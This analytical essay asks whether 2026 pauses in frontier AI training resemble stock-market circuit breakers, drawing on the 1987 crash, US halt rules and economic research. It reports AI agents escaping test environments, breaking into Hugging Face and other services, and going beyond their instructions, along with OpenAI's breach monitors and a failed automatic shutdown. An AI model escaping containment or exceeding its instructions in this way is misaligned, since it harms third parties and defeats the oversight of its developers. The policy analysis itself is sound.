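# Whether short pauses in frontier AI training behave like market circuit breakers

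## How trading halts work and how frontier models are trained

A trading halt is a temporary stop in trading in one security or a whole market. Exchanges halt trading when prices move very fast, when a company has important news to announce, or when their own systems fail. The best-known kind is the circuit breaker, which starts automatically when a price crosses a published threshold and lasts for a preset time. US exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, and economists still disagree about how much good they do.

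A training pause is a temporary stop or postponement of some stage in the training of a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. Such pauses were mostly proposals until 2026. That year, OpenAI stopped its own model training after a security breach (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), and Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). People defend these pauses with reasons similar to those exchanges give for trading halts, which can be judged against almost four decades of market evidence. Whether that evidence applies to AI depends on how the two kinds of stop work.

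### The crash of 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. Its largest one-day fall in the 1929 crash was 12.8 percent. President Reagan appointed a panel, chaired by Nicholas Brady, to find out what had happened. Its report, known as the Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988), came out within about two months.

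The panel traced the first falls, in the week before, to bad trade figures and a tax proposal that hurt the shares of takeover targets. Selling regardless of price then turned the decline into a rout. Many institutions used portfolio insurance, a strategy that aims to limit losses by selling more and more as the market drops. On 19 October, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock, and three sold the equivalent of $2.8 billion in stock index futures, which are contracts on the later level of an index. Other traders saw these sales coming and sold first. Only about 3 percent of US shares changed hands during the break, yet share values fell by roughly $1 trillion.

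By Tuesday the problems had reached settlement and lending. Some clearing houses, which settle trades between firms, paid late. Rumours spread about who could still pay their debts, and lenders grew reluctant to lend until the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, provided money and reassurance.

The Brady report argues that circuit breakers have three benefits. A halt gives firms time to settle up and check that everyone is solvent. It also helps price discovery, the process by which trading brings a price into line with what people know about value. Traders have time to think, and exchanges can publish the imbalance between buy and sell orders, which attracts buyers who think the price is too low. Finally, even before a crisis, a halt written into the rules reminds large investors that they cannot sell huge amounts in a few minutes, so they have less reason to adopt strategies that assume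 they can.

The panel granted that halts may lock investors in and interfere with hedging, but argued that trading breaks down in a violent market anyway. In October 1987 order systems clogged, telephone lines jammed and exchanges suspended trading piecemeal. The panel preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". It also insisted that trading in stocks, futures and options stop together, because they formed one market in practice. When the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system became useless for trading between stocks and futures, the futures market lost buyers it badly needed, and the resulting discount on futures pushed stock prices down further.

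John Phelan, who ran that exchange, agreed with much of the analysis but did not endorse the call for circuit breakers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Head Backs Panel’s Crash Analysis*. Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan supported them, but only for extraordinary events. "Hopefully, we won’t see a circuit breaker trigger," he told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*.

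### The US rules on an example day

The rules of 1988 stopped stock trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400, which at the time meant about 12 and 20 percent. Because the thresholds were set in points, they became smaller in percentage terms as the index rose. When a circuit breaker first halted trading, on 27 October 1997, the threshold was 350 points, a fall of only 4.54 percent. The Dow had fallen that much on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998) concluded that market conditions had not called for a halt. Exchanges switched to percentage thresholds in 1998.

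The present thresholds date from 2012 and followed the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the market dropped 9 percent and rebounded without reaching the 10 percent drop then needed for a halt. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, made the thresholds permanent in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which called the evidence that halts calm volatility "not conclusive".

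A market-wide halt now depends on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. According to the investor guide *Stock market circuit breakers*, trading stops for 15 minutes if the index falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and for another 15 if it falls 13 percent. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. until the normal close at 4:00. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day.

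Monday 9 March 2020 shows the rules at work. Over the weekend news of the COVID-19 epidemic had worsened and Saudi Arabia had announced plans to pump more oil. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by representatives of the exchanges and advisers from trading firms, gives the timeline:

- **Overnight:** S&P 500 futures fell 5 percent and hit their price limit, a rule that forbids trades beyond a set distance from a reference price without stopping trade inside it.
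- **9:30 a.m.:** The stock market opened. As a 7 percent fall came to look likely, the New York Stock Exchange started a conference call with other exchanges, regulators and clearing bodies, which stayed open until every stock had reopened.
- **9:34:13:** The index crossed the threshold, at 2,764.21 by the count of Ponczek and Hajric (2020), in *Market-wide stock trading halts 15 minutes after S&P 500 falls 7%*. Automatic messages halted more than 9,000 securities. Staff at the futures exchange had to stop trading there by hand, which took about a minute.
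- **9:49:13:** Reopening auctions began.
- **4:00 p.m.:** The index closed 7.6 percent below Friday's level, after climbing back to 5.5 percent below it shortly after the halt.

After a halt, a stock reopens through an auction, in which the exchange matches as many orders as it can at a single price instead of trading them separately. During the halt, most traders can still enter and cancel orders, which wait in a queue, and the exchange publishes the imbalance between buyers and sellers. If no orders match, it publishes a quote and ordinary trading starts from there. Other exchanges wait until a stock's home exchange has reopened it, so a 15-minute halt can last longer. On each of the four days in March 2020 when the circuit breaker went off, it took up to another 15 minutes for all the S&P 500 stocks to reopen. Since October 2020, index futures have resumed trading ten minutes into a halt,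 five minutes before stocks, so that a fresh price is available for the auctions.

Single stocks have their own rule, under which trades must stay within a band around the stock's average price over the preceding five minutes. For most stocks, the band extends 5, 10 or 20 percent on each side. If the price reaches the edge and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock halts for five minutes. The rule combines a price limit with a circuit breaker, and unlike the market-wide halts, it applies to rises as well as falls. An earlier version had only the halt, triggered by a 10 percent move within five minutes. It halted trading in large stocks too often, sometimes because of an erroneous trade, and the reopening auctions were poor, according to a presentation from the Jacobs Levy Center (2023) at the University of Pennsylvania.

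Exchanges and regulators can also halt trading at their discretion. *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020), a memo from the law firm Shearman, distinguishes these powers from the automatic mechanisms. The most familiar use is a halt for pending news, such as a merger or a regulator's decision on a drug. According to *Circuit breakers explained*, from the traders' website Pro Trader Dashboard, this halt lets all investors receive the news at once.

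| Kind of stop | What sets it off | When it ends | Trade in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | A published price threshold | After a fixed time | None |
| Price limit | A price at the edge of its permitted range | When the price moves back or the range changes | Allowed inside the range |
| Discretionary halt for news | A decision by an exchange or regulator | Once the news is out | None in that security |
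| Scheduled close | The clock | At the next opening | None in the regular session |

Two of these differences matter for AI. First, a halt for news has an exit condition, which must be met before the stopped activity can restart, whereas a circuit breaker expires whether or not anyone has learned anything. Second, traders cannot trigger or prevent a scheduled close.

### How developers build a frontier model

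A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how it responds to an input. The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns from a large amount of data. In the standard method, a program has the model predict the next fragment of a text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this process on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as writing software that must pass certain checks, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good results.

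Testing follows, though much of it starts during training. Staff and outside assessors look for dangerous abilities and for behaviour the developer did not intend. The developer's employees then normally work with the model before its release to customers, and some of that work goes into building the next model. The stages of different models overlap, so one company may be pretraining a model, applying reinforcement learning to a second and selling a third.

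Developers can pause pretraining or reinforcement learning at almost any point because they save copies of the model during training and can resume from the latest one. Postponing a run that has not begun is even simpler. Developers can also impose a set waiting period after training, during which a new model may not be used to build more capable ones. Delaying release has a limited effect because employees can keep using the finished model. Testing is the only stage that should continue during a safety pause.

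Stopping one stage of training also leaves developers with other ways to make models more capable. They can still run small experiments, design the next training run and buy chips. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that planned AI laws were largely based on the assumption that more capable models would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer when it answers. A pause confined to pretraining would not cover those methods either.

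### Pause, slowdown and ban

A pause stops work until a set date or until an exit condition is met, while a ban has no planned end. A slowdown lowers the rate of progress without stopping work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating the time at which developers in a given jurisdiction reach a specified level of capability.

Public debate often conflates pausing the whole field with delaying a single model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to one stage of one model's development. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for slowing down instead. He was presumably referring to stopping or pausing the whole field.

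In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the best-known call for a pause, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but the large developers did not pause.

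Later that year, a group who all thought AI was dangerous debated the idea but could not agree on what a pause was. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of the debate, reports that none of them would defend the simple six-month version, although many had signed the letter. Most expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause. The developers most likely to comply were those that cared most about safety, so they would fall behind the others.

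Some participants preferred what the blog calls a "surgical" pause, taken just before AI becomes dangerous. They reasoned that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, goes better with more advanced models to study. Such a pause should last slightly less than the lead over the nearest rival, so a two-year lead would allow a pause of almost two years. However, nobody may know when the dangerous point is near or how long the lead is. Others wanted to pause until a regulator was in place. This gives the pause an exit condition instead of a fixed length, but if nobody can meet the condition, the pause is in practice a ban. Matthew Barnett warned that temporary stops tend to become permanent, and cited the moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests.

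### The comparison as an argument

Put as an argument, the case for expecting training pauses to work as trading halts are supposed to work has four premises:

1. A stop lets knowledge catch up before the next decision.
2. Expecting a stop does not provoke worse haste beforehand.
3. Activity resumes in better order than it would have had without the stop.
4. The stopped activity does not simply move elsewhere.

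If all four hold, a short pause makes the next step in training safer. Each can fail either because it is false of markets or because it is true of markets for reasons that have no counterpart in AI development.

Exchanges openly justify halts by information catch-up, the claim that people use a stop to learn what they need. Stacey Cunningham, as president of the New York Stock Exchange, wrote that halts exist "so that investors have time to absorb information" (quoted in IFLR's *PRIMER*). Anthropic gave a slightly different reason for its delay, saying it wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. That is closer to the Brady panel's point about settling up and checking solvency. A developer might make good improvements during a pause even if it learned little.

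Economists use the term "magnet effect" for the tendency of people to act sooner as a threshold approaches, which makes reaching it more likely. The premise about haste is that this doesn't happen. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets suspected a similar effect in 1997, when fear of an early close may have sped up the market's fall in the last 25 minutes of trading. A developer that expects a pause has a similar motive to start a training run early.

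Trading halts and training pauses seem to differ most in how they end. A stock market reopens through an auction designed for this, but training has no equivalent. Critics of the 2023 letter feared a compute overhang, which is unused capacity in chips or methods that allows capability to jump quickly once a restriction ends.

The Brady panel wanted all linked markets to halt at once because it worried about displacement, the movement of stopped activity to another place, developer or kind of work. US exchanges now do this under common rules, but AI developers have no such arrangement. According to a commentary from Fudan University on one proposal for a collective, verified pause, the proposal's proponents expected much less from a single laboratory stopping alone, because it would fall behind its competitors without achieving its wider safety aims.

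Writers have compared finance and AI before, but mostly to answer other questions. *Useful Is Not Governable*, by the blogger meelod, draws lessons for AI agents, systems that take actions by themselves, from Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012. The essay concerns limits on agents already in use, and it does not discuss training pauses or test the analogy against data. It does raise a difficulty that applies equally to training. Markets produce prices continuously, so an exchange can halt trading when a price crosses a threshold. Harm from AI may be slow, diffuse and hard to price, which would leave no obvious number to trigger a halt. No one appears to have examined, premise by premise, whether the evidence on trading halts applies to training pauses. (An unrelated technique that makes models refuse harmful requests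 is also called "circuit breakers".)

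## Whether the training pauses of 2026 were circuit breakers

Five features define a market-wide circuit breaker: a published threshold, an automatic trigger, a fixed length, a stop for every participant and a known way to restart. The trading halt of 9 March 2020 had all five.

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed frontier training several times in 2026. None of those pauses had all five features of a circuit breaker, and most had none in full. A waiting period that Anthropic announced in November comes closest. It has a published rule and a fixed length, but it binds only Anthropic.

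### What OpenAI stopped in the summer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July.

Press accounts differ on when the company first paused in response. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, a report for the Associated Press, put the pause in July. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company first mentioned pausing some work in early August, and gave a different reason: the hacking ability of Astra, a model it had not yet released. Both dates are right, because OpenAI stopped several things at different times. The fullest account is OpenAI's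 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which the company put out on 18 August. It covers four separate stops:

- **Risky runs:** Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then went through the remaining work item by item.
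- **Astra:** From 7 August it stopped any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Much of that work was still waiting on 18 August.
- **Reinforcement learning:** For two weeks it did no reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release. OpenAI gave no dates, but the two weeks were over by 18 August.
- **The largest run:** It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and set no date for starting it.

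The stop in July therefore followed the breach, and the one in early August followed the tests of Astra. Altman's remarks support the earlier date. Axios reported that he was saying by late July that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. The public heard about the two-week pause only after it had ended.

OpenAI made all these decisions itself. It told the White House that it would delay Astra's release, but a White House official called this voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Altman also gave a broader reason than the breach or Astra, saying that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company also shifted resources towards safety, Heath reported in TIME's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

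The conditions for ending the pauses varied. Work with Astra could restart, beginning with safety research, once staff had moved it into a more secure environment. The largest run had to wait until smaller runs provided more evidence that the model would behave as intended. OpenAI used the two-week pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, but it did not publish a test that either had to pass.

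### The stop in September

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models reached an outside service on the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, testing them, and running them with tools. The pause lasted eleven days, until 1 October. Customers could still use ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报.

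OpenAI's incident report ties the pause to the event of 20 September, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) pointed out. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the same cause. OpenAI announced the pause on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Condon reported that the decision to halt came "just hours after" that disclosure, which makes the government websites look like the cause. By then, however, the pause was already five days old. The Associated Press had the order of the announcements right, but that order is weak evidence of why OpenAI stopped.

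The Beijing report adds to the confusion by giving the September announcement the title of OpenAI's 18 August post, which was about a different pause with a different cause.

OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". According to TechSpot, it intended to check its repairs and have testers attack the new defences. It also abandoned the run in which the incident happened and planned a new one with more alignment work. On 23 October, OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes the new offline environments and its own models' attacks on them. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported the same day that reinforcement learning and internal use had resumed. By then OpenAI had been training again for about three weeks.

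### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Within two weeks it had paused some of its own training, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*. The pause followed a review in which Anthropic found that its models had got out of test environments three times. It froze the settings of some reinforcement learning environments, suspended training it considered non-essential and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, according to the 北京商报 report. Too little is known about the pause's length or exit condition to test it against the five features.

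In the better-known case, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would postpone pretraining from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Amodei would extend it if safety progress by January did not satisfy the company. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research.

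In the same essay, Amodei announced that after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He called this an experiment and a small first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. He proposes that the law require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

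The wait ends after 14 days, regardless of what anyone has learned by then. Only one use of the model has to wait, so Anthropic can spend the two weeks testing it or using it for other work. Anthropic also controls when the wait begins, because it decides which models advance the frontier and when training is complete. A rule that starts the wait at the end of training would also need to cover copies saved during training. Otherwise staff could do capability research with an almost finished model.

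### Thresholds and triggers

The Astra case came closest to crossing a published threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, sets out levels of dangerous ability and what the company will do when a model reaches them. A model counts as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems that matter, without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on the evening of 6 August the company concluded it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. It told the public the next day. As Axios noted, the framework requires OpenAI to slow development in such a case until the right safeguards are in place.

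This is a real threshold with a prescribed response, but anyone can check whether the S&P 500 has fallen 7 percent, while only OpenAI had Astra's test results. It based its conclusion on those results and the opinions of experts. It also acted before establishing that Astra had the dangerous ability, because it could not rule it out. That is sensible when a danger is hard to measure, but it leaves the company to decide how much doubt is enough to act on.

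The companies can also rewrite their own thresholds. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if its models showed certain capabilities, but it weakened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework to add safeguards during training. US exchanges cannot change their circuit breakers on their own, because the SEC has to approve the rules.

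None of the company-wide pauses began automatically, but OpenAI has something close to an automatic trigger for single training runs, which it described in its post of 18 August. Detectors monitor a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated checkers. If these find that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

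OpenAI's rule resembles the one that halts a single stock when its price stays at the edge of its band. Under both rules, the stop happens unless something prevents it. But exchanges automate the stock rule, while OpenAI's rule relies on people to carry out the stop and sets no length for the pause.

The incident of 20 September tested this kind of system. The alert came within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown that should then have ended the run failed, TechSpot reported, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. By comparison, the manual halt at the futures exchange on 9 March 2020 took about a minute. Exchanges rehearse and use their halts often enough to find such faults, and a developer that wants to rely on an automatic stop would have to do the same.

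Even if the shutdown had worked, it would have ended only one run. OpenAI's staff separately decided to stop all training of the most capable models.

### How the pauses ended and whom they bound

Every pause except the waiting period was set to end when a condition was met, although Anthropic also gave a minimum length. A condition suits the purpose better than a fixed length, because if a developer stops over an insecure environment, it makes little sense to restart after two weeks if the environment hasn't changed.

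The weakness of these pauses is that each company judges for itself whether the condition for ending its pause has been met. A trading halt for pending news ends when the news is out, which any investor can check. OpenAI resumed in October when it was confident in its safeguards, and Anthropic will start pretraining when it is satisfied with its progress. Outsiders cannot check either judgment directly. A fixed length is cruder, but a company can't shorten it by persuading itself that it is ready.

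Traders also know in advance how a market will reopen. In the summer, OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a reopening auction was to release each piece of paused work once it met the new security requirements. This gave research teams a known route back to work, but nobody could have known the requirements beforehand because the company was still defining them during the pause.

No pause bound more than one developer. When OpenAI paused training in August, Anthropic at first continued, and when OpenAI paused again in September, nobody required its rivals to do the same. The US government did not want to intervene either. President Trump told reporters that week that the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

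The comparison with an exchange is slightly off, because an exchange halts other people's trading and loses little beyond some fees, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic halted their own work. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later described the September pause as having come "at a real competitive cost". The two companies acted more like a trading firm that switches off its own faulty software while the exchange stays open. Such a firm has a strong reason to stop if the fault is costing it money, but less reason if most of the harm would fall on others.

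### What "pre-announced" means

Exchanges announce the rule for a circuit breaker in advance, but nobody knows when prices will fall far enough to trigger a halt. Once a halt begins, everyone knows the earliest time trading can resume. A scheduled close is more predictable because traders know in advance when it will begin and end.

Anthropic's delay had in effect already begun when Amodei spoke on the last day of November, the month in which pretraining was supposed to start. Anthropic had not published a rule under which it would delay a run. Amodei announced in advance only that the company would decide in January, the earliest the run might begin, whether to start or wait longer.

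OpenAI gave even less warning. It announced the September stop five days after the incident, and the two-week pause only after it had ended. In September it also said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops and new problems emerge. People can therefore expect another pause, but without a published rule they can't work out when it will happen.

The 14-day wait is the only one of these measures whose trigger and length Anthropic announced in advance. Staff, rivals and investors know that it will follow each new frontier model, but they may not know the date it begins, because Anthropic does not have to say when it has finished training a model.

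People can only rush to beat a stop they expect, so the magnet effect is more of a risk for the waiting period than for the September pause. Announcing a rule in advance also lets outsiders hold the company to it. Anthropic would be breaking a public commitment if it used a new model for capability research on the tenth day, whereas OpenAI made no commitment to its two-week pause.

### Proposals that would come closer

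Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. They want AI developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

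Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. This would give regulators a number, which a circuit breaker needs and AI has so far lacked, but it is doubtful that perplexity is the right one. OpenAI held back work on Astra because of what the model might do to computer systems, which perplexity would not show directly. Altman and Brockman also want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is a separate question. As Constantin noted, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

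Amodei's outline for legislation also includes a threshold rule that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match, according to ABC News. Unlike any pause in 2026, either proposal could bind every developer that signed up or came under the law.

Both would work more like price limits than circuit breakers. Developers could keep working below the threshold indefinitely, just as traders can keep trading inside the permitted range. They could go beyond it only by showing that they had better safeguards, not by waiting for a set time to pass.

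### The closest market counterparts

The pauses after the July breach and the September incident most resemble a halt an exchange calls when its own systems fail. In both cases, containment failed and OpenAI stopped to repair it. The restriction on Astra is more like a halt for pending news, because OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the model was and whether its safeguards were adequate before going further.

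Anthropic's delay may be most like an exchange opening late to finish work on its systems. It has no close match among the common kinds of halt, because nothing had gone wrong, no particular news was due and no training run was under way.

The waiting period resembles a scheduled market close in that it comes regularly and ends on schedule. Over many models, however, it would act as a speed limit, as Amodei intends. If each new model helps to build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most about 26 generations a year, even if building took no time. A 60-day wait would allow six and a 90-day wait four. At today's speeds, the 14-day wait adds little delay, only about 8 percent if a generation takes six months to build. If AI cut the build time to two weeks, the same wait would double the time per generation.

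The table compares the pauses feature by feature.

| Pause | Published threshold | Automatic trigger | Fixed length | All developers stopped | Known way to restart | Closest market counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July breach | No | No | No | No | Partly | Halt after a system failure |
| OpenAI, work with Astra from 7 August | Yes, but without a number | No | No | No | Partly | Halt for pending news |
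| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | No | No | No | No | Partly | Halt after a system failure |
| Anthropic, pretraining moved from November to January | No | No | No, only a minimum | No | No | Late opening |
| Anthropic, 14-day waiting period | Yes, the end of training | Partly, as Anthropic decides which models count | Yes | No | Yes, when the time is up | Scheduled close or speed limit |

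## What trading halts do to information, prices and volatility

Information catch-up works only if traders learn something useful during a halt, though not necessarily about companies or the economy. According to one well-known theory, they learn the price at which their own orders will go through.

### Why buyers hold back in a crash

In a crash, plenty of investors may think that shares are cheap and still not buy. Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, explained this by transactional risk, which is uncertainty about the price at which an order will go through. The argument has five steps:

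1. Many investors try to sell at once, possibly for reasons unrelated to what the companies are worth.
2. Other investors would buy at a discount, and they have two ways to do so. A market order buys at whatever price is available when it arrives. A limit order buys only at a stated price or better.
3. Neither works well. A market order may go through far from the price on the screen. A limit order avoids that, but the buyer has to choose a price without knowing what everyone else is ordering. It also tends to go through when the market is dropping past it, perhaps because of bad news that the buyer has not heard.
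4. Buyers therefore order little or nothing, so the price falls further and becomes even harder to predict.
5. A halt lets orders collect. As in the Brady panel's argument, the published imbalance then brings buyers back, because it shows them roughly where the price will settle.

Greenwald and Stein wrote that a circuit breaker should aim "to reduce transactional risk in an effort to stimulate value-buyer responsiveness". Value buyers are investors who buy when they think a share's price has fallen below its worth. The economist Lucy Ackert quotes them in *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, her review of the research for the UK Government Office for Science.

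The clogged order systems of October 1987 fit this account. According to Peter Fortune, an economist writing in the Boston Federal Reserve's review in 1993, investors placing an order could not tell from the current price what price they would get. Backlogs also left old prices on display, which made the published indices unreliable. Computers now fill orders far faster, but the problem remains. During the flash crash of 2010, some shares traded for one cent and others for $100,000, according to Ackert's review.

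Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 buyers each expect a share to be worth $100 next week, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of $5. They order more when they expect a larger profit and less when the risk is greater:

shares wanted per buyer = 500 × ($100 − expected price) ÷ (variance of value + variance of execution price)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the 500 stands for the buyers' appetite for risk. The rule assumes that the two risks are unrelated. Sellers want to get rid of 100,000 shares at any price, so each buyer has to take 100.

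If buyers know the price they will pay, they take those shares at $95, because 500 × 5 ÷ 25 = 100. Now suppose orders fill so slowly and prices swing so much that the execution price has a standard deviation of $10. The total variance rises from 25 to 125, and buyers take the same shares only when they expect to pay $75, even though their estimate of what the share is worth hasn't changed.

| Situation | Uncertainty about value | Uncertainty about execution price | Price at which buyers take all the shares |
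|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers know the price they will pay | $5 | None | $95 |
| Trading continues through the crash | $5 | $10 | $75 |
| A halt removes half the uncertainty about execution | $5 | $5 | $90 |
| A halt removes all of it, but buyers become less sure of the value | $10 | None | $80 |

In this account, the benefit comes from what buyers can see during the halt and from the auction at the end. If buyers learned nothing during the halt, the price would remain at $75. Traders already hold the information before the halt, but each knows only their own plans, so the exchange just has to gather it. A developer that pauses because it does not understand its model, however, may need knowledge that nobody has yet.

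### What a halt can destroy

The main objection is that trading itself produces information. An investor who has learned something about a company rarely publishes it but will buy or sell, and others can then infer from the price that something has changed. A halt stops them from learning this way. The last row of the table shows the harm this can do. If buyers' uncertainty about value grew from $5 to a little over $11 during the halt, even a perfect auction would bring the price back only to $75, where it would have been without a halt.

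Eugene Fama argued after the 1987 crash that halts merely postpone volatility (the size of price swings) until trading resumes. In *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2017) contrast this with Ananth Madhavan's case for periodic auctions. He argued that continuous trading may stop working when some traders know much more than others, and that a temporary switch to auctions lets enough buy and sell orders build up.

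Evidence from ordinary closing times can support either view. If news arrived at a steady rate and trading itself did not affect volatility, the standard deviation of price changes over T closed hours would be √T times that of one trading hour. Kenneth French and Richard Roll tested this on US stocks from 1963 to 1982. Fortune reports that they found only about 10 percent of normal volatility over weekends and 27 percent over midweek holidays. He took this as a sign that trading adds volatility and that halts might calm a market. But prices may also move less because people with information cannot trade on it, which would leave prices out of date. Fortune also warned that weekends are weak evidence about a halt in a panic, because everyone expects them.

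Lawrence Harris argued that whether a halt helps depends on why prices are moving. In his view, a halt gives better-informed traders time to step in when uninformed traders are selling in a rush, but it only keeps prices wrong for longer when they are responding to real news. Utpal Bhattacharya and Matthew Spiegel found support for this distinction in New York halts from 1974 to 1988. Prices kept moving in the same direction after halts for news but tended to reverse after halts for order imbalances.

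An exchange that halts trading automatically cannot tell which case it is in, since it sees only the price.

### Finding a fair comparison

Trading halts occur when prices are already moving sharply, which makes their effects hard to measure. In the United States between 2012 and 2015, stocks moved by 11 percent on average around halts in individual stocks (Marshall, Rogers and Zechman, 2018, *Why can't I trade?*). Anyone who compares a halted stock with an ordinary one will mistake the turmoil that caused the halt for an effect of it. Comparing the same stock before and after a halt makes the halt look more calming than it was, because a burst of volatility usually dies down anyway.

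Single cases don't show what a halt does either, because nobody knows what the market would have done without it. On 13 October 1989, stops in index futures did not seem to steady the stock market, Fortune writes, but on 23 July 1990 futures rebounded sharply after a 16-minute stop and held their gains.

Economists have therefore compared halts with similar periods in which trading continued. *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (Lee, Ready and Seguin, 1994) matched real halts with "pseudohalts", periods of the same length and at the same time of day when trading continued despite a similar price move relative to the market. This controls for the size of the move but not its cause. Exchange officials decided when to halt trading, and they may have done so for the news they expected to matter most.

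Hautsch and Horvath looked back to a time before the rule existed. They studied the five-minute halts that US exchanges introduced for single stocks after the flash crash. Nasdaq had 1,513 of these between June 2010 and June 2014, and 195 had enough trading on both sides for close measurement. For comparison, the economists collected 1,755 earlier moves of more than 5 percent within five minutes, matched by stock and direction. They then calculated:

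effect of the halt = (change in the halted stock since an hour before the halt) − (change in the comparison case since an hour before its price move)

The subtraction is meant to remove the effects that any sharp price move would have, with or without a halt. It works only if the two periods were alike. The economists found no significant difference between them in average trading volume, volatility or trading costs, but computer trading may have changed in ways that don't show up in those averages. Also, until April 2013 a stock had to move 10 percent to be halted but only 5 percent to count as a comparison case, so some of the halted stocks may have been in worse trouble before the halt.

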